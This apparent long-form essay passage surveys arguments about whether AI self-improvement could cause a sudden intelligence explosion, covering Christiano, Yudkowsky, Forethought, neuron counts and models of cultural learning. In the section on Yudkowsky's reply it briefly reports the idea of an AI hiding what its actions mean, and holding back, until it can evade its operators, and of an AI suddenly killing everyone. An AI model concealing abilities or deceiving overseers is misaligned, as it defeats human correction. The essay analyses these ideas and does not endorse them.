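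The chip industry is a more recent example. As it became harder to shrink transistors, AI companies got more computing power by buying far more chips. The largest AI data centre listed by the research organisation Epoch AI has the computing power of about 700,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, draws about 1.1 gigawatts and cost $35 billion. The companies got round the obstacle, but this required power stations and construction, which take more than a brilliant idea.

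Another worry is that Vinding's reasoning would have failed in the past. He lists technologies that have little room left to improve. Many electric motors and pumps are about 90 per cent efficient, signals already cross the Earth at close to the speed of light, and solar cells, which have become more than forty times as efficient since the late 1800s, could at most roughly double their efficiency. One of his readers replied that somebody two thousand years ago could have pointed out that farming, cities and trade were gains nobody could repeat, and wrongly concluded that growth would never speed up again. Vinding answered that people in the ancient world had not reached a limit as basic as the speed of light, and had not seen growth decline through several doublings of the economy. That difference matters, but his list is still selective. Another reader pointed out that crushing rock is only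 about 1 per cent efficient, and that heat pumps are far below their theoretical limit. Progress also comes from new technologies that would not be on any such list.

Vinding allows that self-improving AI could make the economy double in less than a year, but he puts the chance at under 20 per cent.

### Why fast growth might not last

Thorstad questions how long rapid growth in machine intelligence could last. He grants, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level, but he denies that there is good reason to expect their intelligence to keep accelerating until it is several orders of magnitude beyond ours. At 2 per cent a year, a thousandfold rise takes almost 350 years. Even if intelligence doubled every two years, the same rise would take 20 years. An explosion therefore needs growth that is extremely fast and stays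 fast. To show how projections of such growth can fail, Thorstad cites a 1960 model that extrapolated past population growth and predicted an infinite population in 2026. In 2019 the United Nations projected that the population would level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

Thorstad offers five reasons for doubt, beginning with the burden of proof. A claim this far outside ordinary experience starts with a low probability, so its defenders need strong evidence, not just a physically possible story. He then compares research to fishing in a pond where people catch the easy fish first. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of research on computer chips fell eighteenfold. This difficulty comes from the problem itself, so an AI researcher would meet it too.

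His next reason is bottlenecks. Better hardware needs mines, factories and power supplies, and it is implausible that all of them could become thousands of times more efficient overnight. Hardware also has physical limits. Transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as a typical atom, and designers can push only so much energy through a circuit before it overheats.

Thorstad's last reason is that intelligence seems to grow more slowly than the computing power behind it. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33 million-fold, from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say computers became 33 million times as intelligent. He cites a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues that covered chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil exploration. In each field, computing power grew exponentially while performance improved at best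 linearly.

This last point depends on the unit of measurement. Chess and Go players use Elo ratings, which are logarithmic. A 400-point lead gives the stronger player odds of about ten to one, and an 800-point lead gives odds of about a hundred to one. So when a player's Elo rating rises linearly, the odds of beating a fixed opponent rise exponentially. Neither Elo points nor odds are obviously the right unit for intelligence. Thorstad can fairly reply that anyone who predicts a thousandfold rise in intelligence should name a unit in which the prediction makes sense, and give a reason to think that a rise in that unit would bring great power.

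Thorstad is most convincing when he examines the arguments for an explosion. Chalmers had supported his proportionality thesis with the example of Alan Turing. He thought Turing was only a little better than the average person as a designer, yet Turing designed a computer while the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad objects that this is a single case from the beginning of the field, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made. Chalmers also confuses intelligence with skill at designing machines, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent without being able to design a computer.

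Bostrom's argument uses a simple formula:

$$\text{rate of improvement} = \frac{\text{optimisation power}}{\text{recalcitrance}}$$

Optimisation power is the amount of design effort, adjusted for quality, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. If effort grows in proportion to the AI's intelligence and recalcitrance stays the same, growth is only exponential. Bostrom got faster growth by assuming that recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises. His evidence was that AI systems might double in capacity every eighteen months under roughly constant effort, a rate similar to past improvements in chips and software. But the effort behind better chips had grown substantially. Thorstad concludes that improvement was getting harder, which would slow the intelligence explosion.

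These are strong objections to Chalmers and Bostrom, but they do not rule out a smaller explosion. If AI squeezed ten years of progress into one and then stalled, that would be an intelligence explosion in the ordinary sense, even if the AI never became a thousand times as intelligent as a person. Progress also need not slow as research gets harder, because AI could add to the number of researchers. The pace would depend on whether the difficulty of research or the number of researchers grew faster.

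### Friction inside AI research

Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves made an older version of the argument in *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011), a reply to the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who expected machines to surpass human abilities by 2045. They argued that progress meets a "complexity brake". As scientists learn more about a natural system such as the brain, they need more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories, so each further step takes longer. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* lists three ways that, according to Allen and Greaves, programmers might get the software for human-level AI: understanding the brain in detail, duplicating it, or creating something equivalent from scratch.

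Allen and Greaves were wrong to think that nobody could write such software without a deep scientific understanding of cognition. Engineers have since trained very capable language models without a detailed theory of how people think, and without fully understanding how the models work. The complexity brake may slow neuroscience, but AI turned out not to depend on neuroscience in the way they supposed.

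Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, applied the idea to building language models in March 2026. In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, he agrees that AI is becoming central to its own development and calls the latest coding assistants superhuman. But he thinks a runaway requires a closed loop in which each model brings a bigger improvement than the last and nothing is lost. He expects friction at every step to make progress look closer to linear than exponential in hindsight.

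Some of the gains from AI self-improvement are lost because the goals are too narrow. AI agents are good at lowering a model's test loss, a measure of its errors on data it has not seen, but a model with a lower test loss is not always more useful to its users. Lambert says that in the later stages of training, more than 90 per cent of the challenge is in getting the last 1 to 3 per cent of performance, especially if developers want to avoid damaging the model's other abilities. The best researchers get many ideas to work together, which is a different skill from improving a single measure.

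Adding more agents also brings diminishing returns. A researcher gains a lot from three or four agents working on different parts of a problem. Some people can make use of thirty or forty, but few could think of three or four hundred worthwhile tasks every day. Copies of the same model also tend to come up with similar solutions, so the ten-thousandth adds much less than the tenth. Finally, people decide which projects get the chips. Lambert considers this a minor source of friction, though he thinks companies are unlikely to give AI billions of dollars' worth of computing to run experiments entirely on its own.

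Lambert's observations are useful because he knows the work, but several describe a loop that still includes people. If an AI could choose good tasks for the other agents, the shortage of human ideas would matter much less. Lambert believes that AI managers will soon run into the same problem, though he gives no measurement to support this. His narrow-goals argument is harder to answer, because even a fully automated laboratory would need a way to tell a useful improvement from a mere increase in score. Lambert rejects a fast takeoff, but he allows that change could still be enormous and that AI might become able to replace most remote workers.

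### A forecast about computing power

Vinding's view led him to forecast that the relative growth in what large models can do would slow within a few years, which can now be checked. In an appendix added in March 2023 and last updated in September 2024, he argued that growth in the computing power behind the largest AI models had been slowing since about 2018. He cited Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser's extrapolation that the average pace since 2012 could not continue beyond 2026 because the cost would exceed the entire output of the American economy. He also cited slow improvement in memory chips and a shortage of good training text.

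Computing power has not come close to a standstill. Vinding's forecast was about the largest models, so the closer comparison is the computing power used to train leading language models, which Epoch AI estimates has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that the world's total AI computing capacity, which also includes chips that serve customers, was doubling every seven months, or more than tripling each year.

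Fivefold a year is very fast, but much slower than the roughly 27-fold a year (750-fold every two years) that Vinding cited for large language models. The two estimates cover different sets of models, so the size of the slowdown is uncertain, but Vinding was probably right that the earlier pace could not last. More recent figures from Epoch AI also give him some support. The new capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. If that continues, growth in total capacity will slow towards 2.5-fold a year. There are signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between generations of chips.

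Vinding's forecast about ability has been much less accurate. AI kept improving rapidly through 2026, and even Lambert, who rejects a fast takeoff, expected the year to feel like a huge step. Slower growth in computing power did not bring the slowdown Vinding expected, either because fivefold growth was still enough or because better methods made up the difference.

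## The view that change could be fast without a decisive moment

Yudkowsky expects both a threshold and very rapid change, while Vinding and Lambert expect neither. The two ideas don't have to go together. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who helped develop the method of training language models on human feedback, thinks AI could transform the world within years, or even months, without reaching a level of ability at which a runaway begins. In June 2022 he published a list called *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. In it he rejects the idea that "AI smart enough to improve itself" is a crucial threshold, because AI will get better at improving itself gradually. He also warns that most thinkers greatly overestimate how long AI will take to go from having a large impact to making the world unrecognisable. He finds Yudkowsky's claims about hard thresholds much less plausible than those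 about speed.

| Author | Is there a decisive threshold? | How fast would change be? |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | Yes, in general ability or in the strength of self-improvement | Hours to a few years, depending on the starting point |
| Byrnes | Yes, the discovery of a new learning algorithm | Perhaps a year for a small team |
| Christiano | No | Probably years, possibly months |
| Hanson | Not for AI built by ordinary engineering | The whole economy might double in a week to a month |
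| Lambert | No | Enormous change, but no fast takeoff |
| Vinding | No | Probably decades |

The range for Yudkowsky comes from Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. Nobody in the table expects a threshold followed by slow change, though that could happen if the self-improvement loop depended on new chip factories.

### A slow takeoff that is not slow

In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. In a fast takeoff, the one-year doubling comes without an earlier four-year doubling. World output now doubles about every 25 years, growing at just under 3 per cent a year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 per cent a year, and doubling in one year requires 100 per cent.

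Christiano's slow takeoff is very fast by ordinary standards. If a one-year doubling came straight after a four-year doubling, the economy would quadruple in five years and the takeoff would still count as slow. Alexander reports that Christiano gives a faster takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

Christiano also argued that a slow takeoff means AI affects the world sooner, because weaker systems have large effects before superintelligence arrives. Yudkowsky called this framing disingenuous (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), because people who expect a slow takeoff usually also expect superintelligence to arrive later, so AI's effects may come later measured from today. He doesn't expect economic growth to reach 3,000 per cent a year at any point. He mainly expects growth of about 5 per cent a year until an AI suddenly kills everyone.

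### The slightly worse AI

Christiano's main argument is that a slightly worse version of a technology is easier to build than the full version, so somebody will probably build it first. In his view, a slightly worse version of an incredibly intelligent AI would already transform the world, with nearly the same effect on growth and military power as the full version. The stronger system will therefore arrive in a world that its predecessors have already changed.

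Competition supports both steps. Suppose a company can raise the money to train an AI that could take over the world. Christiano argues that six months earlier, it would almost certainly have been worthwhile for someone to spend half as much on an AI that could merely transform the world, and to collect six months of enormous profits. A large jump requires that nobody has built a valuable intermediate system, and investors look for such opportunities.

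Neglected fields have more cheap, overlooked improvements. In the 2021 discussion, Christiano suggested that Go programs improved rapidly partly because the work shifted from a single programmer to a large team at Google's DeepMind. He guessed that the world was spending about $10 billion a year on AI research, and expected this to reach trillions before a takeoff. Spending has since risen, as the cost of the largest data centres shows. Heavy spending makes such improvements less likely, but a new idea could still work far better than the old ones.

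The same reasoning applies to when AI overtakes human researchers. If AI's contribution to research grows steadily, it will be about as large as the human contribution when it overtakes it. Christiano asked why AI would overtake humans only once it could double its ability in ten seconds, and not when doubling still took a year. He suggested estimating the speed of takeoff from the rate of progress at the crossover, and guessed that AI would then take about a year to double its impact.

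Progress could still become extremely fast after that. Christiano imagined AI that makes the whole field of AI research move twice as fast. Six months later the pace might double again, then again after three months, and so on. If the intervals kept halving, all the later doublings would fit into one year:

$$6 + 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + \dots = 12 \text{ months}$$

Taken literally, this means infinite growth in finite time, which Ord points out is impossible unless the generation time rapidly approaches zero. But even the first few doublings would be an intelligence explosion, and no single doubling would be decisive.

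Christiano does, however, think a hard takeoff would be very likely if people refused to use AI to speed up AI research, or were unable to, for reasons unrelated to its abilities, and then began to. AI's abilities would have grown unused in the meantime, so their effects would come all at once. This could happen if a ban on automated AI research collapsed.

### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky agrees that weaker systems will come before stronger ones, but he doubts that they will have nearly as much effect. An AI built with nineteen of the twenty critical insights might not have 95 per cent of its successor's ability. Greater ability also does not lead smoothly to greater impact. An AI that could hide 95 per cent of what its actions mean from its operators would have a reason to delay acting until it was certain that it could hide everything. An AI that designed a vaccine in an hour instead of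 a day would change little while approval stayed slow.

In his 2022 list, Christiano responds to the point about hiding by arguing that developers constantly train AI systems to do impressive things, which weeds out systems that hold back. That seems right for abilities that developers test and reward, but it is less reassuring about abilities that nobody thinks to ask for.

Yudkowsky also rejects the argument from competition. He thinks it assumes that everyone can safely use the strongest AI they can build, and that no laboratory has a large technical lead. His counterexample was AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, which did far better than people in the field expected. He thought only DeepMind knew how to combine so many existing ideas in one system. He added that an exciting result can cause a jump in spending, since a company's board may put $100 million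 into scaling up a prototype that cost much less.

More broadly, Yudkowsky objects that Christiano treats smooth progress as the default and then shows only that each argument for a jump might fail. He thinks human evolution is positive evidence that a small change in design can bring a huge gain in generality. Christiano answers that evolution did not select chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas AI companies try very hard to make their products useful.

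They also disagreed about self-improvement. Christiano had written that AI mediocre at improving itself will come before AI great at it. Yudkowsky replied that a neutron multiplication factor of 0.999 behaves very differently from one of 1.001, and that the mediocre AI might come only a month, or an hour, before the great one. As with Fermi's pile, the difference between the two factors takes hundreds of generations to show, so an hour would be enough only if the generations were extremely short.

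### Feedback above one before takeoff

In 2022, Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute defended the institute's earlier work in *Why all the fuss about recursive self-improvement?* They explain that the argument about recursive self-improvement was meant for people who doubted that AI could far surpass humans. They think it still shows that AI could do so, but they also think AI might become catastrophically dangerous before it improves itself much. If an AI's mind is complicated and messy, it might find designing dangerous technology easier than redesigning itself. One reader objected that self-improvement had been more than a debating point, because the institute had once planned to build a self-improving AI.

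Christiano replied under the post that he thought Soares and Yudkowsky saw the crucial event as the moment when the feedback factor, *k*, rises above one. As he understood their view, early AI improves only some parts of its design and soon stops finding gains, until a single innovation lets it keep improving without people. Christiano himself expected *k* to be above one well before takeoff, while people still did much of the research. Progress would already be feeding on itself, but slowly by human standards, and it would speed up as AI took over more of the work.

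He also saw no reason why AI should be unusually good at AI research. He guessed, using numbers he described as made up, that AI would surpass people at between 15 and 60 per cent of other tasks before it surpassed them at AI research. The improvements would resemble ordinary research, and firms could share them much as they do now.

Soares answered that self-improvement wasn't the main source of his disagreement. He expected the important step to be whichever came first, the threshold for self-improvement or something like the one that humans crossed and chimpanzees did not. He guessed that he or Yudkowsky had confused these thresholds in the past, and apologised. This is a substantial concession, because it shifts much of the case for a sudden jump from the mathematics of feedback to human evolution.

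Christiano's reply doesn't rule out a threshold in the feedback itself. Even if *k* is already above one with human researchers and chip factories included, progress could speed up sharply when *k* for the AI-only part of the loop, which is analogous to the prompt neutrons in Fermi's pile, rose above one. The size of the speedup would depend on how much faster that part was than the rest of the loop.

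### Three loops with different delays

Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) separates the feedback into three loops and estimates the delay in each. In the software loop, AI finds better training methods, produces better data and improves finished models. The main delay is training a new leading model, which takes about three months, though adjusting an existing one takes less time. In the chip technology loop, AI does the research of companies such as Nvidia, which designs chips, and ASML, which makes the machines that print them. Manufacturers then need many months to adopt the new technology and produce a stock of chips. In the chip production loop, AI and robots mine the raw materials and build and run the factories, and building new factories takes years.

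By these figures, the software loop might run about ten times as fast as a loop that needs new factories. The gap in Fermi's pile was much larger, so AI progress could speed up a great deal once software alone could sustain it, but by much less than a nuclear reaction would.

Forethought describes three possible intelligence explosions, each driven by more feedback loops than the last. The software loop might be enough by itself (a software intelligence explosion). If it is too weak, adding better chip technology might be enough, and if not, adding growth in chip production might be. A stall in software would therefore not rule out a later explosion. Forethought puts the chance that progress accelerates at about 50 per cent with software alone and about 90 per cent with all three loops, leaving aside obstacles such as regulation and war.

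Suppose, for illustration, that each improvement leads to 0.7 more through software and, several years later, another 0.5 through chips. The software loop alone dies out, because the first improvement brings a total of only 1/(1 − 0.7), or about 3.3. But each of those 3.3 also leads to half an improvement through chips, so the next round starts with about 1.7 improvements instead of one. If a round takes three years, the number of improvements doubles about every four years. Progress surges, slows down and then grows again at the pace of the chip industry.

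Forethought calls a path like this the bumpy scenario. Software rapidly improves about a thousandfold and then slows, and the broader explosion begins later. In its gradual scenario, neither software nor chip technology is enough to accelerate progress, which starts at roughly its 2020 to 2024 pace and speeds up only as AI and robots expand chip production. In its rapid scenario, software improves at least a millionfold within months, and the resulting AI shortens the delays in the other loops before progress can slow.

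Whether the later loops matter depends on how much growth they allow. Forethought measures this growth in effective compute, which combines raw computing power with gains in software efficiency. It estimates that software could multiply effective compute by about a trillion, chip technology by another million, and chip production by another 100,000 using energy captured on Earth. The software figure is especially uncertain because more than half of its twelve factors of ten come from a guess about how far AI could surpass the learning efficiency of the human brain.

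The slower explosions would also be harder for one project to control, so FOOM is most plausible if better software is enough to drive an explosion. A software explosion would favour whoever had the most chips and the best algorithms, possibly a single American company. One that depended on chip technology would give influence to Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, and one that depended on chip production might favour China and the Gulf states, which can expand their industry quickly.

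In this view, unlike in Vinding's argument, bottlenecks such as slow factories delay the explosion but stop being a fixed limit once AI and robots can build more factories. The robots would have to be able to do nearly all the physical work, and any essential job they could not do would hold back the rest.

### How to tell the views apart

Christiano expects a gradual acceleration shared among several projects, which would be hard to reconcile with Yudkowsky's narrow border. In a comment under Soares's post, he said he expected that by the time AI doubles the pace of AI research, similar systems would be producing at least hundreds of billions of dollars of value a year in other fields, and most likely about a trillion. If one project went from a slight speedup to an overwhelming one within weeks, while its rivals' systems were much less useful, he would be wrong and Yudkowsky's view would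 look much stronger.

Valuable AI products are weaker evidence because Yudkowsky's current view allows for them. Stronger evidence should come from what happens as AI takes over the last parts of research that humans still do.

Measuring how long each doubling in the pace of research takes would help distinguish Christiano's view from the view that bottlenecks will prevent an explosion. Christiano expects each doubling to take less time than the last as AI does more of the work. If doublings took longer even as AI took over nearly all the work, because researchers were waiting for chips, experiments or human decisions, that would favour the bottleneck view.

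Forethought's broader explosion is harder to test, since slow software progress alone would not refute it. The case for a later explosion would be weak if AI and robots had taken over most chip design and factory construction, but new factories still took as long to build and chip output grew no faster.

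## Did human intelligence cross a threshold?

The human species is the best-known evidence for a threshold in general ability. Humans and chimpanzees shared an ancestor about six million years ago. The brain has since more than tripled in size in the human line, but it still has the same basic parts. Yet humans have landed on the moon, while chimpanzees use stones to crack nuts. Yudkowsky and Soares infer that a fairly small change in a mind's design can enormously increase what it can do, and that the same could happen with AI.

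The inference depends on the brain having changed only modestly and on that change explaining the technology. Neuron counts support the first claim. It is much less clear that better individual brains explain the technology, because a person with a modern brain who grew up alone would invent almost none of it.

### A large primate brain

Neuroscientists long looked for something exceptional in the human brain, such as its size relative to the body. Herculano-Houzel (2009), in *The Human Brain in Numbers*, argued that the human brain is an ordinary primate brain, only bigger. The textbook figure was 100 billion neurons, but none of the senior neuroscientists she asked could cite an original source for it. Her group ground brain tissue into a uniform liquid and counted the cells, first in rodents and other primates and then in humans.

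Brain weight rises with neuron count at different rates in different orders of mammals. A rodent brain with ten times as many neurons is about 35 times as heavy, because the neurons also get bigger. A primate brain with ten times as many is only about 11 times as heavy. By the primate rule, a brain of 1.5 kilograms should have 93 billion neurons, and the human brain has about 86 billion. A rodent brain of that weight would have 12 billion. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, disputes the 86 billion figure and puts the plausible range at 61 to 99 billion, but even the top of that range is only slightly above the prediction.

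Humans have about three times as many neurons as chimpanzees, which have an estimated 28 billion, while gorillas have 33 billion, according to *Can a few non‐coding mutations make a human brain?*. A large total is not enough by itself for human-level intelligence. Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014), in *The elephant brain in numbers*, counted 257 billion neurons in an African elephant, but 97.5 per cent of them were in the cerebellum, at the back of the brain. The rest of the elephant's brain had about six billion, fewer than the 16 billion in the human cerebral cortex alone.

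Herculano-Houzel points out that the threefold increase in neurons from gorillas to humans is about the same size as the increase from baboons to gorillas. The earlier increase did not produce a technical civilisation. She suggests that ability may rise exponentially with the number of neurons and might show a "thresholding effect" at some critical point. This is speculation that no measurement supports, and she also allows that the size and wiring of particular regions may matter. The neuron counts are therefore compatible with a threshold in the brain, but also with a decisive change elsewhere.

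They also fit the bottleneck view in one respect. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* suggests that energy supply may limit the number of neurons in other great apes, and that human ancestors overcame this limit. If so, the human brain grew when an energy shortage outside the brain eased.

### Toddlers and apes on the same tests

If humans differed from apes only in having more general intelligence, they should outperform apes by a similar margin on every kind of mental task. Herrmann, Call and colleagues tested this prediction in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007) by giving the same tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. The children could talk but were years away from school. Each participant spent three to five hours on the tasks. The physical tasks involved space, quantities and causes, such as following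 a hidden reward as its container moved. The social tasks involved learning from others, communicating, and working out what someone saw or intended.

| Share of correct responses | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Learning a solution by watching | 86% | 10% | 7% |

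The children matched the chimpanzees on physical tasks and scored about twice as high on social ones. The largest gap was in learning by watching. Herrmann and colleagues conclude that humans evolved special skills for learning what their group knows, and that most of the later difference between adult humans and apes comes from these skills. They concede that humans could instead be specialised for understanding unseen causes, including other people's thoughts, because the children also did better on several physical tasks that required them to infer a hidden cause.

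Differences besides species complicate the comparison. *The mismeasure of ape social cognition* argues that studies of this kind systematically confuse the effects of species with those of circumstances. Only the apes sit in cages, and the two groups also differ in age, preparation and recruitment. In this study, a parent also accompanied each child. A cage ought to lower apes' scores on physical tasks as well, and the chimpanzees scored no lower than the children on those. But a barrier may lower scores more when the task depends on interacting with a human.

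A further result casts doubt on the physical half. In *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012) gave the tests to 18 macaques and baboons. These monkeys did about as well as apes, which have much larger brains. Apes may be no better than monkeys at these tasks, or the tests may be too coarse to detect differences in general intelligence. If the tests are too coarse, we can learn little from the tie between toddlers and chimpanzees. Toddlers' brains are also still developing, so the tie cannot show that adult humans lack a general advantage. The gap in social learning is better evidence, because it is so large and because culture requires that skill.

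### What people know together

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich has collected cases of European explorers who starved in places where local people lived well. In 1861 Robert Burke and William Wills ran out of supplies at Cooper Creek in the Australian interior. They ate nardoo, a fern that the local Yandruwandha people also ate, but evidently skipped steps in its preparation that make it safe as a staple. Though they ate their fill, they grew weaker and died. They had modern human brains, but could not work out in a few weeks what the Yandruwandha had learned over generations. Henrich chose cases in which explorers failed, and hungry, exhausted men do not reason at their best. Even so, the cases show that an individual's intelligence may be of little use without the right knowledge from earlier generations.

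Tasmanians may have lost knowledge after rising seas cut them off from mainland Australia roughly ten thousand years ago. Over the following millennia they stopped making bone tools and eating fish, and when Europeans arrived they used far fewer kinds of tool than mainlanders did. Henrich argues that this happened because most learners fall short of the expert they copy. In a large population, a few learners surpass the expert by luck and make up for the loss, but a population of a few thousand has fewer such learners, so its most difficult skills decay.

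This account has serious critics. Tasmanians may have had good reasons to drop bone tools and fishing, because the climate and their other food sources had changed. Comparisons between hunter-gatherer societies give mixed results on whether larger populations have more complex tools. The effect of population size in Henrich's model also depends heavily on the assumption that everyone learns from the most skilled person. The Tasmanian record shows that a toolkit can shrink with no change in people's brains, but it does not establish that a small population was the cause.

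Experimenters can vary group size while holding other things fixed. Maxime Derex and colleagues had players in groups of two to sixteen learn to make a simple arrowhead and a more complicated fishing net in a computer game. The larger groups were better at keeping and improving both skills. Derex and Robert Boyd later compared groups of equal size and found that partly separated groups reached complex solutions that fully connected groups never found. When everyone could copy everyone, they all settled on the same early success. The review *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs* reports that paper aeroplanes, hand-axes and baskets also improve more along a chain of participants who can teach or talk to each other. In some experiments, technology improved even though the participants did not understand why it worked. These experiments last only minutes or hours, so they demonstrate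 a mechanism but don't measure how much of human history it explains.

In 2016, Michael Muthukrishna and Henrich combined such findings into the idea of a collective brain, in which a society's rate of innovation depends on how many people it connects, how accurately they learn from one another and how much their ideas vary. Culture can improve that accuracy. *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain* lists language, teaching and breaking a task into simpler steps among the improvements, and describes compulsory schooling as a response to the Industrial Revolution. This evidence underlies Vinding's observation that technology has changed beyond recognition in 20,000 years while brains have hardly changed.

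### A threshold in copying

Cumulative culture is knowledge and technique that build up over generations beyond what one person could invent alone. The ability to accumulate culture may have a threshold, even though culture itself grows by small additions.

*One cultural parent makes no culture* (Enquist, Strimling and colleagues, 2010) models a skill that animals can only learn from each other. Each young animal watches one adult, chosen at random, and if that adult has the skill, the youngster learns it with probability *p*. The share of animals with the skill is therefore multiplied by *p* every generation. Even if *p* is 0.9 and every animal has the skill at the start, only 35 per cent have it after ten generations and about half a per cent after fifty. A *p* of 0.9 would be unusually accurate copying. Birdsong, one of the best cases among animals, has an error rate of 15 to 25 per cent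 per generation, even though young birds learn over many sessions from several tutors.

Now let each youngster try to learn from *n* different adults. If *x* is the share of animals with the skill, the share in the next generation is

$$x_{t+1} = 1 - (1 - p\,x_t)^n$$

because a youngster misses the skill only if all *n* attempts fail. While the skill is rare, the right-hand side is close to *pn* times *x*. The skill therefore spreads if *pn* is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1. With two adults and a *p* of 0.45, a rare skill shrinks by a tenth each generation. With a *p* of 0.55 it grows by a tenth each generation until about a third of the population has it.

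A small change in the product *pn* around 1 makes the same kind of difference as a small change in the multiplication factor of Fermi's pile. In a finite population, chance eventually wipes out any skill, but near the threshold a small gain in accuracy turns short-lived skills into what Enquist and colleagues call "virtually immortal" ones. This is a threshold for keeping knowledge. A skill that passes it spreads and then levels off, and the model includes no way for skills to improve.

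*Transmission fidelity is the key to the build-up of cumulative culture* (Lewis and Laland, 2012) also models the improvement of skills. Its simulated group begins with two of ten basic skills. At each of 5,000 steps, the group invents another basic skill, combines two skills it has, modifies one or loses one. Culture accumulated only when losses made up at most half of all events, and accumulation jumped when that share fell from 50 to 40 per cent. The loss rate explained 75 per cent of the variation in how cumulative the culture became, while the rate of new invention made no significant difference.

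The position of this threshold follows almost directly from how the simulation counts items. A successful invention, combination or modification adds one item and a loss removes one, so a group cannot accumulate items if more than half its steps are losses. At a loss rate of 0.4, it gains about 0.2 items a step, or roughly 1,000 over the whole run. Loss was also the most important factor in further simulations where the rates varied independently. A harder problem is that the loss rate is only a proxy for the accuracy of copying, and Lewis and Laland note that nobody has measured typical accuracy in different species. Chimpanzees may therefore be just below the threshold or far below it.

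Passing the threshold did not guarantee rapid growth either. Lewis and Laland compared two sets of groups with the same loss rate, 0.4, and assumed that more skills lead to more events. In groups that mostly invented skills from scratch, the number of skills levelled off because they soon ran out of basic skills to invent. The number grew exponentially in groups that mostly modified and combined the skills they had.

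Unlike the previous two models, the one in *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* (Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues, 2018) lets brains evolve. It simulates 50 groups whose members inherit their brain size and their tendency to learn alone or from others. Bigger brains are harder to sustain but hold more useful knowledge. When copying is accurate enough, knowledge builds up and makes bigger brains worthwhile, and those brains hold still more knowledge. Animals come to rely more on social learning only if copying is accurate relative to how well they can work things out alone. Social learning is also hard to get started, because copying helps only when somebody already knows something worth copying. That may help explain why many species learn from each other but only one has built up a technical civilisation.

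The line between humans and other animals may still be less sharp than the models suggest. Homing pigeons improve their routes over successive generations, and *Cumulative route improvements spontaneously emerge in artificial navigators* reproduces the effect in simulated birds that lack sophisticated communication or thought. *Brokering peace in the ape (culture) wars* recounts the primatologist Christophe Boesch's complaint that researchers demanded proof of imitation or teaching in apes but took it for granted in people.

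### Would the jump happen again?

Christiano replied to the argument from evolution that chimpanzees were not selected for usefulness. Being slightly better at technology did little to help an animal with no culture to learn from, so evolution passed over easy improvements. Once the ability became an advantage, selection improved it quickly. Engineers who wanted a technically gifted ape from the beginning would have made those improvements much earlier, producing a series of increasingly useful apes.

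In the simulations of Muthukrishna and colleagues, the reward for social learning grows with the stock of knowledge, which fits this account well. But the account gives reason to expect gradual progress only in the abilities that developers aim for. Developers first trained language models to predict text, and many of the models' other skills came as by-products. An ability that nobody measures or rewards could still appear as abruptly as human technology did.

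Defenders of FOOM can fairly reply to the evidence about culture that culture itself required a cognitive change. The apes in Herrmann's study grew up in close contact with people but still learned very little by watching. Chimpanzees cannot join human culture however much they are exposed to it, so something about human brains must have made it possible. On this account, human intelligence did cross a threshold, in the ability to learn from others.

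On this account, humans did cross a threshold, but it is less useful for forecasting AI. Language models have already learned from the writing of millions of people, and anyone who has a finished model can copy it exactly. In Enquist's model, this means that *p* is 1 and a single parent is enough. Today's AI has therefore already crossed this threshold, and we can learn very little from the evolution of humans from apes about whether another lies ahead.

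### Are brains already near the limit?

In *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* (2023), the engineer Jacob Cannell accepts that humans went through a FOOM but argues that AI will probably not repeat it. He is replying to the idea that an AI could become many orders of magnitude more intelligent within days. That would require far more hardware, far more efficient hardware or far more efficient software, and he considers each unlikely.

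Yudkowsky estimated that the brain's computation is about half a million times less efficient than thermodynamics permits. Cannell answers that a design can be far from a physical limit and still be close to the best available compromise between speed, size, energy and reliability. He estimates that the brain performs perhaps 10¹⁴ operations a second at its synapses, the connections between neurons, on 10 watts, or about 10⁻¹³ joules per operation. A millionfold improvement in efficiency would leave roughly one electronvolt per operation, which he thinks is too little for reliable computing by any machine that erases information as it works. Reversible computers avoid this erasure, but he expects them to be much larger or slower, or to need much more error correction.

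Cannell guessed that training a human-level AI would take between 10²⁴ and 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and that the world had fewer than a million suitable chips. Each chip could do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so a million could do 6 × 10²⁶ in a week. If human level took 10²⁶ operations and the next level took ten times as many, even an AI that seized every chip would need more than a week to go up one level. This limit has weakened a great deal since 2023, because a single data centre can now have more than half the computing power of those million chips.

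On software, Cannell takes the opposite view from Byrnes, who thinks the cortex's learning algorithm is still undiscovered. Cannell thinks that separate lineages repeatedly evolved similar solutions and that AI researchers have now rediscovered them as neural networks. He concludes that a dramatically better design is unlikely to exist close to current ones.

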